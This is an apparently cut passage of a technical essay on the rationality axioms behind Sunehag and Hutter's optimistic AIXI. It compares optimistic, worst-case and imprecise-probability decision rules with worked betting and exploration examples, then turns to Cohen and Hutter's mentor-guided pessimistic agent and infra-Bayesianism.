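If a strictly rational agent accepts a bet with a positive expected reward, it must reject the opposite bet. In *Optimistic AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter removed this symmetry so that an agent could accept both sides. They wanted AIXI to use several priors, or even infinitely many, instead of one. They say that this makes the choice of a prior or reference machine less arbitrary, and that proving the agent learns to act well then requires weaker assumptions about the true environment.

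The 2015 article illustrates the second advantage with programming languages. A designer who cannot decide whether to measure program length in C, Haskell or the lambda calculus (a minimal formal language for computation) can include a prior for each. Sunehag and Hutter say that this reduces the problem but does not fully resolve it. The designer still has to decide which machines are natural enough to include.

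### From accepting to rejecting

In the 2015 article, an agent is a "rational optimist", or "weakly rational", if it satisfies the four axioms in the right-hand column below. Z is again the set of acceptable bets and Z̃ the set of rejectable ones.

| | Strict axioms | Looser axioms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every bet is acceptable, rejectable or both. | Every bet is acceptable or rejectable, but never both: x ∈ Z if and only if x ∉ Z̃. |
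| 2 | A bet is acceptable exactly when its opposite is rejectable. | If a bet is rejectable, its opposite is not: if x ∈ Z̃, then −x ∉ Z̃. |
| 3 | Positive multiples and sums of acceptable bets are acceptable. | Positive multiples and sums of rejectable bets are rejectable: if x, y ∈ Z̃ and λ, γ > 0, then λx + γy ∈ Z̃. |
| 4 | The agent must accept every sure profit. | The agent must reject every sure loss: if x_k < 0 for every k, then x ∈ Z̃ and x ∉ Z. |

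A separate axiom for sure profits is no longer necessary. If x is a sure profit, then −x is a sure loss, which the agent must reject. By the second axiom, the agent then cannot reject x, so by the first axiom it must accept x.

Sunehag and Hutter relax the symmetry axiom by keeping only one of its two directions, which they call "Optimism". An agent that rejects one side of a bet must still accept the other, but it may now accept both. Given the third axiom, Optimism requires only that the agent accept the zero bet. An agent that rejected both x and −x would have to reject their sum, which is the zero bet, and Optimism forbids this because the zero bet is its own opposite. Without the second axiom, an agent could reject every bet, including sure profits.

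Dropping half of the symmetry axiom would change very little by itself. Suppose an agent could accept both sides of a bet, but still had to accept at least one side of every bet, accept any sum of acceptable bets, and refuse a sure loss. The proof for the strict axioms would still work, so the agent would have a single probability distribution. It would gain some freedom only over bets with an expected reward of zero.

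To get a set of distributions, Sunehag and Hutter also had to apply the convexity requirement to rejectable bets instead of acceptable ones. The two versions are equivalent under the strict axioms, because the rejectable bets are the mirror image of the acceptable ones, but they are very different once half of that symmetry is dropped.

### Accepting a bet if any distribution favours it

For an event with finitely many outcomes, the representation theorem states that a rational optimist has a set P of probability distributions, its belief set, such that

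{x : Σ pᵢxᵢ > 0 for some p in P} ⊆ Z ⊆ {x : Σ pᵢxᵢ ≥ 0 for some p in P}.

The agent accepts a bet if at least one distribution in the set gives the bet a positive expected reward, and rejects it if every distribution gives it a negative one. If the highest expected reward is zero, the theorem does not determine the decision, although the axioms require the agent to accept the zero bet.

Suppose an agent's belief set contains two distributions over rain and dry weather, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.3).

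| Bet (rain, dry) | Expected reward under (0.4, 0.6) | Expected reward under (0.7, 0.3) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | −0.2 | 0.4 | Accept |
| (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.4 | Accept |
| (1, −3) | −1.4 | −0.2 | Reject |
| (−1, 3) | 1.4 | 0.2 | Accept |
| (−2, 1) | −0.2 | −1.1 | Reject |
| (−3, 2) | 0 | −1.5 | The theorem leaves it open |

The agent accepts both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), because the first looks good if rain is likely and the second looks good if it is not. It acts like a committee whose members each assign a different probability to rain, and which accepts a bet if any one member approves it.

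If a ticket pays 1 when it rains, this agent buys it at any price below 0.7 and sells it at any price above 0.4. Between those prices it will do either. A strictly rational agent uses the same threshold for buying and selling. It rejects half the plane of possible bets, while the optimistic agent rejects only a narrower wedge, where the expected reward is negative at both rain probabilities, 0.4 and 0.7.

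The proof is similar to the one for strict agents, but starts with the set Z̃ of rejected bets. By the third axiom, Z̃ is a convex cone. Let C be its closure. Z̃ is not the whole space, because the agent accepts sure profits. The closure of a convex set that is not the whole space is not the whole space either, so C excludes some bets.

If a bet x lies outside C, a hyperplane separates it from C, and because C is a cone, we can choose one that passes through zero. So there are coefficients p₁, …, p_m such that the weighted sum Σ pᵢxᵢ is positive for x but never positive for a bet in C. Let P be the set of all lists of coefficients, not all zero, whose weighted sum is never positive for a bet in C. Then C consists of exactly the bets for which no list in P gives a positive sum.

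None of these coefficients can be negative, because C contains every sure loss. As in the strict case, dividing each list by its total gives a probability distribution.

If some distribution in P gives a bet a positive expected reward, the bet lies outside C, so the agent does not reject it and, by the first axiom, accepts it. If every distribution in P gives the bet a negative expected reward, then the highest of these expected rewards is also negative, because P is closed and bounded, and it stays negative if the bet changes slightly. The bet is therefore in the interior of C. Adding the boundary to a convex set does not enlarge its interior, so the bet is in Z̃ and the agent rejects it.

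Conversely, an agent satisfies all four axioms if it has any non-empty, closed set of distributions and rejects exactly those bets whose highest expected reward over the set is negative. The axioms therefore don't limit how varied the set can be. If the set contains every possible distribution, a bet's highest expected reward is its largest entry, so the agent rejects only bets that lose in every outcome. It would pay 999 for a lottery ticket with a prize of 1,000, no matter how many tickets had been sold.

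In reinforcement learning, each member of the belief set is an environment, which may itself be a mixture with its own prior. In the button example, the belief set could contain one mixture with a prior of 0.05 on the generous environment and another with a prior of 0.7. Changing from "always left" to "try right once" has an expected gain of −0.225 in the first and 3.35 in the second, so a rational optimist accepts the change.

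### How many distributions are needed?

Sunehag and Hutter add that one can always replace P with a set "the size of the alphabet", meaning one with as many distributions as there are outcomes. This is true for two outcomes, because a bet's expected reward changes linearly with the probability of rain and so is highest at one end of the range. In the example above, adding (0.5, 0.5) to the belief set would not change any decision.

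With three outcomes it is false. The distributions over three outcomes form a triangle, with a distribution that is certain of one outcome at each corner. Take the disc of all distributions within a distance of 0.2 from the centre, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If m is the average of a bet's three rewards, the bet's highest expected reward over the disc is

m + 0.2 √(Σ(xᵢ − m)²).

An agent that rejects a bet exactly when this number is negative is a rational optimist.

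Three distributions could not represent the same agent. They would all have to lie in the disc, because for any distribution outside it, some bet has a positive expected reward under that distribution and a negative one under every distribution in the disc. But a triangle with its corners in the disc leaves part of the disc uncovered, and for any uncovered point there is a bet that is favourable there and unfavourable at all three corners.

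For example, take three evenly spaced points on the edge of the disc, approximately (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.50). The bet (−2.4, 0.6, 0.6) has an expected reward of about −0.15 under the second and third, and a much lower one under the first, so an agent with only these three distributions would reject it. An agent with the whole disc accepts it, because the disc also contains a distribution close to (0.17, 0.415, 0.415), under which the expected reward is about 0.09. No finite set of distributions can reproduce all of that agent's decisions, because the mixtures of a finite set form at most a polygon, which cannot match the disc exactly.

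Carathéodory's theorem implies that each distribution in a closed convex set of distributions over m outcomes is a weighted average of at most m of the set's extreme points. But different distributions may need different extreme points, so the theorem does not limit how many the whole set requires.

The rest of the representation theorem holds without the claim about size. The error matters because the 2015 article later assumes that its optimistic agents have finite belief sets, which the axioms do not guarantee. In practice the assumption may make little difference. Replacing the disc with twenty evenly spaced points on its edge gives nearly the same decisions, since it lowers the highest expected reward of a bet by at most 0.0025 times the square root in the formula.

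### Is a strict agent also a rational optimist?

Read literally, the axioms do not allow a strictly rational agent to be a rational optimist, although one would expect it to be a rational optimist whose belief set has one member. Every strictly rational agent treats the zero bet as both acceptable and rejectable, and the first of the looser axioms does not allow any bet to be both.

The solution is to settle ties in favour of accepting, so that the agent accepts every bet that was acceptable to it and rejects only the others. The bets it now rejects satisfy the convexity axiom. Suppose it rejects x and y but accepts x + y. Since it rejects y, it accepts −y by the strict axioms. It must then accept the sum of x + y and −y, which is x, and this contradicts its rejection of x. The other three axioms are easy to check, and the agent's probabilities stay the same.

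An agent that settles every tie by rejecting breaks the second axiom. For example, if it gives rain a probability of 0.5, it rejects both (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

### Upper and lower expectations

For an agent with a belief set, a bet has a lowest and a highest expected reward across the distributions in the set. Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability calls these the bet's *lower expectation* and *upper expectation*. A rational optimist accepts a bet if its upper expectation is positive and rejects it if its upper expectation is negative. Walley's agent accepts a bet only if its lower expectation is not negative.

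With the two distributions used above, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains has a lower expectation of 0.4 and an upper expectation of 0.7. Walley's agent buys below 0.4, sells above 0.7, and does not trade between those prices. The optimist buys below 0.7 and sells above 0.4.

Reversing a bet turns its lowest expected reward into its highest, with the opposite sign:

upper expectation of x = −(lower expectation of −x).

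Apart from ties, the optimist rejects a bet exactly when Walley's agent would accept the opposite bet even if it paid slightly less. Changing the sign of every bet turns the optimist's rules for rejecting into Walley's rules for accepting. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge the connection, and also compare their axioms to the multiple-prior model that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. The mathematics of the belief set was therefore already known, and Sunehag and Hutter's contribution was to let the agent act on the upper expectation.

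Upper expectations also explain why convexity now applies to rejection. The upper expectation of a sum is never higher than the sum of the upper expectations, because the same distribution must be used for both bets. The sum of two bets with negative upper expectations therefore also has a negative upper expectation, but the same rule doesn't hold for positive ones. For example, the bets (−1, 1) and (1, −2) have upper expectations of 0.2 and 0.1, so the agent accepts each separately, but their sum, (0, −1), has an upper expectation of −0.3.

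AIXI in the narrow sense may already have something like a belief set. Some hypotheses in its mixture predict only the beginning of a history, so the probabilities of what comes next can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that people sometimes interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, but argue that it is equally natural to interpret it as total ignorance about what happens next.

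Suppose the mixture gives rain a probability of 0.5 and dry weather 0.3, leaving 0.2 unassigned. If the missing 0.2 represents ignorance, it could belong to either outcome, so the belief set contains every distribution that gives rain a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. The lowest expected value of a ticket that pays 1 if it rains is then 0.5. The ticket has the same value if the missing 0.2 is instead the probability of death, and death pays nothing. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth says that interpreting AIXI's mixture as a set of distributions recovers the usual value function when rewards are discounted and never negative. He also obtains a wider class of value functions, for which the best agents follow the worst-case rule. So even if AIXI has a belief set, its standard definition takes the worst case over that set, and an optimistic AIXI would need a different rule.

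### Why would an agent accept both sides of a bet?

Sunehag and Hutter give three reasons for dropping the requirement. The first is that the agent takes only one bet at a time. This makes optimism less dangerous but is not a reason to want it, and the rewards from successive bets still add up.

The other two reasons are about learning. First, the agent sometimes sees the outcome only if it accepts the bet, as when it must press a button to find out what the button does. Second, what it learns early can increase its rewards for a long time afterwards. Sunehag and Hutter contrast this with passive prediction, where the agent sees the outcome whatever it does. In that setting, they say, people typically combine a set of distributions with caution. But an agent that has to act needs to take risks to get the experience it learns from.

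However, a Bayes-mixture agent that plans for its whole life already takes the value of information into account, because when it compares policies, it includes everything it would do with what it learned. With γ = 0.9, an agent that gives the generous environment a probability of only 0.1 still tries the right button. It expects to lose 0.4 on that press, but the possible later rewards are worth more. *From AGI to ASI* says that AIXI settles the trade-off it faces in an unknown environment "automatically, or rather, implicitly", by planning with its uncertain beliefs and updating them. Adding optimism would count the reward from learning twice and make such an agent explore more than its own beliefs justify.

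Sunehag and Hutter accept this for an agent that can plan its whole life, and they regard the strict axioms as appropriate for it, but they argue that no practical agent can plan that far. Their example is MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that Joel Veness, Hutter and others developed in 2011 to approximate AIXI. It simulates possible futures to estimate the value of its actions, but in the tasks its developers tested, the simulations stop at the end of the current episode. An agent that plans for one game of Pac-Man when the real task is a thousand games has little reason to try anything that would help only in later games, so it may keep a very poor strategy indefinitely. To deal with this, its developers added random moves.

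In the button example, whether the agent tries the right button depends on its planning horizon. Suppose the agent plans n presses ahead without discounting. Always pressing left earns n/2. Trying right once earns n if the environment is generous and (n − 1)/2 if it is barren. The agent tries the right button only if its probability for the generous environment is above 1/(n + 1).

| Presses the agent plans ahead | Probability above which it tries the right button |
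|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

If the agent gives the generous environment a probability of 0.1 and plans five presses ahead, it presses left. It learns nothing from this, so it makes the same plan again and never presses right. If the task lasts 1,000 presses, always pressing left earns 500, whereas trying right once raises the expected total to about 550. The agent is strictly rational about each five-press plan, but its expected reward over the whole task is lower than it could be, even by its own probabilities.

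Optimism can compensate for the short horizon. If the belief set contains probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 for the generous environment, the agent tries the right button even when it plans only one press ahead, since 0.6 is above 0.5. But if the highest probability in the set is 0.4, it presses left forever. The amount of optimism needed depends on the gap between the planning horizon and the length of the task, and under the looser axioms the designer chooses that amount. Optimism also requires extra computation because the agent has to plan for each member of its belief set, yet limited computing power was the reason for the short horizon.

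Random moves and phases of pure exploration can also overcome a short horizon, but Sunehag and Hutter object that they waste effort on options that cannot be worth taking. Suppose one option returns between 0.7 and 0.8 and another between 0 and 0.3. Some algorithms explore by choosing the most uncertain option, which of these two is the second. Switching to it loses at least 0.4, so the looser axioms forbid the switch. Now suppose a third option returns between 0.2 and 0.85. If all returns in each range are equally likely, switching from the first option to the third loses 0.225 on average, so a strict agent with those beliefs refuses. But the third option might be the best, so an optimist may try it if some distribution in its belief set makes high returns likely enough. In their other 2012 paper, Sunehag and Hutter likewise present optimism as an alternative to "explicitly enforced bursts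 of exploration".

The looser axioms still poorly describe an agent that takes bets in order to learn. Suppose an agent gives each of two outcomes a probability of 0.5, sees the outcome only if it bets, and will gain 0.2 later from knowing it. The bets (1, −1.1) and (−1.1, 1) each have an expected reward of −0.05, but the information makes either worth taking. The agent looks like an optimist to an observer who sees only the immediate rewards. If the stakes are 100 times larger, the expected loss grows to 5 while the information is still worth only 0.2, so the agent refuses both bets.

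A rational optimist cannot make this distinction because, under the third axiom, if it accepts a bet at one scale, it accepts every positive multiple of it. If its belief set contains probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 for the first outcome, it takes both bets at any stakes. The problem is less serious in the 2015 article's reinforcement learning setting, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, which limits the stakes. Even there, the agent's willingness to explore depends only on the odds, not on how much it could gain from what it learns.

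*Optimistic AIXI* gives a further reason that does not depend on limited computing power. According to Sunehag and Hutter, AIXI with geometric discounting "stops exploring prematurely", and optimism alleviates this. Stopping is premature only by a standard other than the agent's own. An agent with a prior of 0.05 on the generous environment and γ = 0.9 never tries the right button because it expects to lose more reward by testing it than it would gain from the information. The agent is right to stop if the discount factor and the prior express what the designer wants and believes. But if the designer also wants it to act well eventually in whichever environment is the true one, maximising expected discounted reward may not be enough.

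## Do the looser axioms require optimism, or also allow caution?

The looser axioms apply to single bets, which an agent can only accept or reject. A reinforcement learning agent has to choose among many policies, so it needs a way to turn decisions about bets into a choice of policy.

In the 2015 article, Sunehag and Hutter again compare options x and y through the bet x − y. They now count x as at least as good as y if this bet lies in the closure of the accepted set, which is the accepted bets together with their boundary. For an agent with a closed belief set, this holds if x's expected reward is at least as high as y's under at least one distribution in the belief set.

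The optimistic rule always selects an option that passes the test against every rival. Suppose x has the highest best-case expected reward, and p is the distribution that gives x this reward. A rival's expected reward under p cannot exceed its best case, which cannot exceed x's. So under p, x is at least as good as every rival. Sunehag and Hutter conclude that the optimistic choice is preferable to all the other bets. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the rivals may also pass the test against x.

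The agent whose belief set contains rain probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7 might have to choose between a sure reward of 0.5 and a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The ticket is better if the probability is 0.7, and the sure reward is better if it is 0.4, so each option passes the test against the other. The optimistic rule picks the ticket, but the test also allows the sure reward.

The test is also not transitive. A sure 0.50 passes against the ticket, and the ticket passes against a sure 0.51, but a sure 0.50 does not pass against a sure 0.51. This could not happen under the strict axioms, because the sum of two acceptable swaps is acceptable. The looser axioms guarantee only that the sum of two rejected bets is rejected.

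Economists had already studied the same relation. *Justifiable preferences* (Lehrer and Teper, 2011) characterises agents that prefer one option to another if at least one distribution in a set gives it a higher expected utility. *Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues, 2016) derives the relation by separating what an agent judges from what it chooses. The agent's judgements are transitive but may be incomplete, while its choices must be complete because it has to choose something. Two assumptions link judgements to choices. If the agent does not judge f to be at least as good as g, it may choose g. If it judges f to be better than g, and small changes to either option would not change that judgement, it always chooses f.

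Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if the judgements meet standard conditions and the choices are continuous, one set of distributions represents both. The agent judges f to be at least as good as g if f does at least as well under every distribution, and it may choose f over g if f does at least as well under some distribution. In a more general version, each distribution carries a penalty for implausibility, and the agent may choose f over g only if, under some distribution, f beats g by at least that distribution's penalty.

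They describe the loss of transitivity as a consequence of requiring completeness. An agent that ranks options by their worst case has complete and transitive preferences, but it violates independence, which says that mixing both options with the same third option in the same proportion should not change which one the agent prefers.

The optimistic rule violates independence too. In the rain example, it ranks the ticket on rain, worth up to 0.7, above a sure 0.65. But if a coin toss decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or a ticket that pays 1 in dry weather, the ranking reverses. Choosing the rain ticket now gives an expected reward of 0.5 whatever the weather, while choosing the sure 0.65 is worth up to 0.325 + 0.3 = 0.625. The pairwise test never reverses in this way, because mixing both options with a third only halves the difference between them. Sunehag and Hutter therefore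 move from one kind of preference to another without an axiom that connects them.

### What else passes the test?

An option passes against every rival if it is best under at least one distribution in the belief set. A strictly rational agent with that distribution as its only belief would choose it.

The worst-case rule also selects an option that passes. Suppose x has the highest worst-case expected reward. For any rival y, take the distribution q under which y does worst. Under q, the expected reward of x is at least the worst case of x, which is at least the worst case of y, so x does at least as well as y. The distribution q may be different for each rival.

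In the earlier two-button example, the mixtures in the belief set give the generous environment probabilities of 0.05 and 0.7. Trying the right button once is slightly worse than always pressing left in the first mixture and much better in the second, so an agent following the optimistic rule tries the right button, while one following the worst-case rule always presses left. Both policies pass the test. Always pressing right fails because trying the right button once is better in both mixtures. An agent can therefore pass the test without ever exploring, although the looser axioms were meant to allow exploration.

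The axioms are stricter about single bets. The agent must accept a switch from "always left" to "try right once", but it must also accept the opposite switch, which gains 0.225 in the first mixture. Its decision depends on which policy it already holds, but an agent choosing its first policy doesn't yet hold either one.

Three further assumptions would yield the optimistic rule:

- The agent strictly prefers any bet it must accept to no bet, and strictly prefers no bet to any bet it must reject.
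- Adding the same sure reward to two options does not change its preference between them.
- Its preferences are transitive.

Suppose x has a higher best case than y, and let c be a number between the two best cases. The agent must accept the bet x − c, so it prefers x to a sure c. It must reject y − c, so it prefers a sure c to y. By transitivity, it prefers x to y.

The first assumption matters most, because it makes "some belief favours this bet" a reason to take the bet, not merely permission. The same argument gives the worst-case rule when applied to Walley's agent, which buys a bet only if it is favourable under every distribution. The second assumption has to be limited to sure rewards, because if it also covered uncertain ones, only a single distribution could satisfy all three.

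### Six bets on a coin

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the rules using a coin whose probability of heads could be anywhere between 0.28 and 0.70. The agent must choose one of six options.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected reward | Highest expected reward | Passes against every rival | Best for some probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
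| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | No | No |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | No | No |

The optimistic rule picks option 2 and the worst-case rule picks option 5. An option that passes against every rival is called "maximal", and an option that is best under some distribution is called "E-admissible". Troffaes proves that optimistic choices are always E-admissible, and that E-admissible choices and worst-case choices are always maximal. In a single decision, then, a strictly rational agent with a favourable prior could make the same choice as an optimist.

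For each other option, there is a belief in the set under which option 5 does at least as well, but option 5 is not best under any belief in the set. It does at least as well as option 2 only when the probability of heads is at least 0.4125, and at least as well as option 3 only when that probability is at most 0.35, so no probability meets both conditions. This seems to count against the worst-case rule, which chooses option 5.

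The objection depends on whether the agent may randomise. If it takes option 2 with probability 1/5 and option 3 with probability 4/5, its expected reward is 2.4 on both heads and tails, which beats option 5 either way. An agent following the worst-case rule would also choose this mixture, because no option has an expected reward above 2.4 when the probability of heads is 0.4. Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility coincide once every random mixture of options is available. Sunehag and Hutter define policies as deterministic, so the two criteria can still differ in their setting.

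The belief set must also include the averages of its members. As in the rain example, an agent whose set contains only the two endpoints, 0.28 and 0.70, accepts and rejects the same single bets as one whose set contains the whole range. But option 3 is best at neither endpoint. The agent's bets therefore determine which options pass the pairwise test, but not whether one of its beliefs makes option 3 the best choice.

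Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare worst-case choice, maximality and E-admissibility in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. All three exclude an option if another has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set, and all three reduce to maximising expected utility if the set has one member. The looser axioms support little beyond these two shared properties.

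The rules also respond differently to new information. Troffaes points out that the sets of maximal and E-admissible options can only shrink as beliefs become more definite. The optimistic choice, however, can switch to an option that was not chosen before. For example, if the agent learns that the probability of heads is at least 0.5, it moves from option 2 to option 1. If it knew nothing about the coin, it would pick option 6 for the 4.1, although option 1 is better whenever the probability of heads is below 0.75.

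### Are agents with exploration phases irrational?

Sunehag and Hutter's three options have returns in the ranges 0 to 0.3 (low), 0.7 to 0.8 (steady) and 0.2 to 0.85 (wide). If the belief set allows any combination of expected returns within these ranges, the optimistic rule picks the wide option, while the worst-case rule picks the steady one, as the strict agent did.

A rule that explores whatever is most uncertain would pick the wide option here, as the optimist does. It would pick the low option, which the looser axioms forbid, only if the wide one were unavailable. So exploration for its own sake breaks the looser axioms only in some cases.

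Sunehag and Hutter nevertheless write that agents that switch explicitly between exploring and exploiting typically fail even their weaker standard of rationality. They give two examples from work by Tor Lattimore. MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning, 2013) runs tests when its remaining candidate environments disagree strongly enough. BayesExp (2014) is a Bayesian agent with added phases of exploration.

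The looser axioms rule out an exploratory policy if a single other policy is better under every distribution in the belief set. Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 0.5, and the candidate environments differ only in whether the right button gives 0.3 or nothing. An agent that presses the right button to find out loses at least 0.2 per press, and what it learns is useless because the left button is better in either case.

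Other tests are harder to condemn. Suppose an agent must open one of two doors, and its choice is final. One door pays 1 at every step forever, and the other pays nothing. The agent can also spend its first step looking through a window, which pays nothing but reveals the right door. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Policy | Door A pays | Door B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Open door A | 10 | 0 |
| Open door B | 0 | 10 |
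| Look first, then open the paying door | 9 | 9 |

Suppose the belief set contains only these two environments. Looking first is better than opening door A if door B pays, and better than opening door B if door A pays, so it passes the test against both. The looser axioms therefore allow looking first, even though its only purpose is to gather information.

The optimist opens a door without looking, because each door has a best case of 10 and looking has a best case of 9. An agent using the worst-case rule looks first, as does a strict agent that gives each door a probability of 0.5. Optimism leads an agent to try actions that might themselves bring high reward, which is different from seeking information. Information has no value within a single known environment, so an optimist with a set of such environments never gives up reward to get it. If the set contained mixtures instead, the optimist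 would look first only if every mixture gave each door a probability above 0.1.

The case against MERL therefore depends on which tests it performs. BayesExp is easier to criticise because it has a single mixture. If this mixture is its whole belief set, any exploration that lowers its expected reward breaks the axioms. A defender would have to give the agent a larger belief set and show that some member favours the exploration.

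Sunehag and Hutter's general framework makes that defence easy. An agent's hypothesis-generating function produces a finite set of environments from the history so far, and its decision function uses this set to choose an action. The axioms restrict only the decision function, so every deterministic agent qualifies if the hypothesis-generating function is unrestricted. At each step, that function could produce a single environment that gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the action it would have taken anyway, and 0 forever otherwise. The optimistic rule would then choose that action.

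Calling an agent irrational therefore requires specifying which hypotheses it may consider, and the axioms about bets don't specify this. Sunehag and Hutter design the rules for choosing hypotheses to secure learning guarantees. One of their agents keeps MERL's criteria for excluding environments but chooses actions by the optimistic rule instead of MERL's. They have good reasons to prefer such an agent, but the preference does not follow from the looser axioms.

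### Axioms for a cautious agent

In a short remark on caution, Sunehag and Hutter say that one can get axioms for rational pessimism by reversing the roles of the accepted set Z and the rejected set Z̃. Taken literally, this would require the agent to accept every sure loss, because one of the looser axioms requires it to reject every sure loss. The sign in that axiom has to change too, so that the agent must accept every sure profit.

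With this correction, the cautious agent accepts positive multiples and sums of acceptable bets, never accepts both sides of a bet, and rejects whatever it does not accept. The representation theorem then gives a belief set P such that

The set Z contains every x for which Σ pᵢxᵢ > 0 for all p in P, and every x in Z satisfies Σ pᵢxᵢ ≥ 0 for all p in P.

Apart from ties, this is Walley's agent.

For this agent, an option x is now at least as good as y only if it does at least as well under every distribution, which is the relation Bewley used. This relation is transitive but often leaves two options unranked, such as the rain ticket and a sure 0.5. The worst-case rule picks the sure 0.5, even though the ticket does better under some distributions.

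One can still exclude every option that some rival beats under all the distributions. The remaining options are exactly those that pass the optimist's test, because "no rival beats x under every distribution" means the same as "against each rival, x does at least as well under some distribution". Reversing the axioms therefore changes which bets an agent accepts, but not which options remain when it chooses among many. Both systems need a further rule to select one of the remaining options.

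Gilboa and Schmeidler supplied axioms for the worst-case rule in 1989. Their options assign a lottery to each state of the world. They assume that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that it likes one option at least as much as another if it likes the first one's result at least as much in every state. They require independence only when both options are mixed with a constant one. Their distinctive axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, requires that an agent indifferent between two options like any mixture of them at least as much as either. They prove that if an agent meets these conditions and is not indifferent between all options, it ranks them by their lowest expected utility, for some utility function, over some closed convex set of distributions.

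The rain example illustrates uncertainty aversion. One option is the ticket on rain. The other is a ticket that pays 1 in dry weather, plus a sure 0.1. Each option's expected reward ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, while half of each pays 0.55 whatever the weather. The worst-case rule ranks this mixture above both options, and the optimistic rule ranks it below both. If the uncertainty aversion axiom is reversed and the others are kept, the theorem yields the optimistic rule, so on this account the two rules differ only in whether the agent likes or dislikes hedging.

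In *Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2010), Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues give the worst-case rule another foundation. Their agent judges one option better than another only if it is better under every distribution in a set, and chooses according to the worst case over the same set. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues begin with the same kind of judgements but allow any choice that can be justified by at least one distribution. They describe the worst-case agent as playing against a malevolent nature, and their own agent as facing a neutral one. Incomplete judgements alone do not determine which rule an agent should follow.

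Not all critics of the strict axioms defend aversion to uncertainty. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) argues that a rational agent should aim for robust choices instead of avoiding unknown probabilities. In his view, robust choices legitimately depend on context and may violate the usual consistency conditions. If those conditions are required, he considers aversion to uncertainty at best "semi-rational". His argument would count against ranking all options by one fixed number, whether the best case or the worst.

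An agent can also combine caution with optimism. Sunehag and Hutter suggest an agent that first excludes any action that would lead to disaster in some environment in its class, then chooses optimistically among the rest. Its choice passes the pairwise test against each excluded action because it does better in the environment where that action is disastrous, and against each remaining action because it is the optimistic choice among them. The method gives no guidance if every action might be disastrous.

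### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents a pessimistic counterpart to the optimistic agent. This agent starts with a prior over a countable class of environments and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects environments from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value among those environments.

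In the two-button example, suppose the agent gives the generous environment a probability of 0.7 and the barren one 0.3. With β = 0.8, the agent keeps both environments, so it presses left. With β = 0.6, it keeps only the generous environment and presses right as if that environment were certain. A low β makes the agent less cautious than an ordinary Bayesian because it ignores the less probable environments.

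With β = 0.8, the agent would never learn what the right button does. Cohen and Hutter solve this with a mentor, perhaps a human, who can choose an action for the agent. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities. It asks when the modeled mentor's value in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or when that worst-case value is zero.

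Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would always press right. Cohen and Hutter scale values to lie between 0 and 1, so the mentor's value in the generous environment is 1, which is 0.5 above the agent's worst-case value of 0.5. If the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, it is smaller than this difference a quarter of the time. The agent draws the generous environment with probability 0.7, so it asks with probability 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. If the environment is generous, one press by the mentor rules out the barren one, and the agent presses right from then on.

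Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is in the agent's class, that the mentor's policy is among the agent's models of the mentor, and that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum. They prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. If the mentor in the example always pressed left, the agent could meet this guarantee without ever trying the right button.

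Their other main result concerns events that have never happened. For any complexity class of events, a designer can choose the class of environments so that, for each such event, a suitable β makes it very probable that the agent never causes the event unless the mentor has caused it first. The designer does not need to know how to specify the event, but the agent is intractable to compute. These results give a practical reason for caution where an unprecedented event could be very harmful, but they do not show that an optimist reasons badly.

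### When part of the world is unpredictable

Cohen and Hutter's guarantees require the true environment to be in the agent's class of environments. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents whose hypotheses can describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one.

For example, a hypothesis about a sequence of bits might require every second bit to be 0 and allow the others to be anything. A cautious agent can bet confidently on the predictable bits and not bet on the rest. An optimistic agent would pay 0.9 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next unpredictable bit is 1, because the hypothesis allows that outcome. It would pay the same for a ticket on 0. Observing more bits would not change this, since the hypothesis does not connect past bits with future ones.

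Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which Wyeth and Hutter cite as an adaptation of imprecise probability to reinforcement learning, assumes that the world stays within the limits set by one of the agent's hypotheses. Within those limits, the world may respond adversarially to the agent's actions. The paper proves bounds on the agent's regret, meaning how far its reward falls short of what the best decision would guarantee if the agent knew the correct hypothesis. That guaranteed reward may be less than the most the agent could have earned. Caution suits this setting because experience may never narrow the range of responses the correct hypothesis allows, whereas optimism helps when a disappointing result rules out a possibility.

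### When does AIXI take the worst case?

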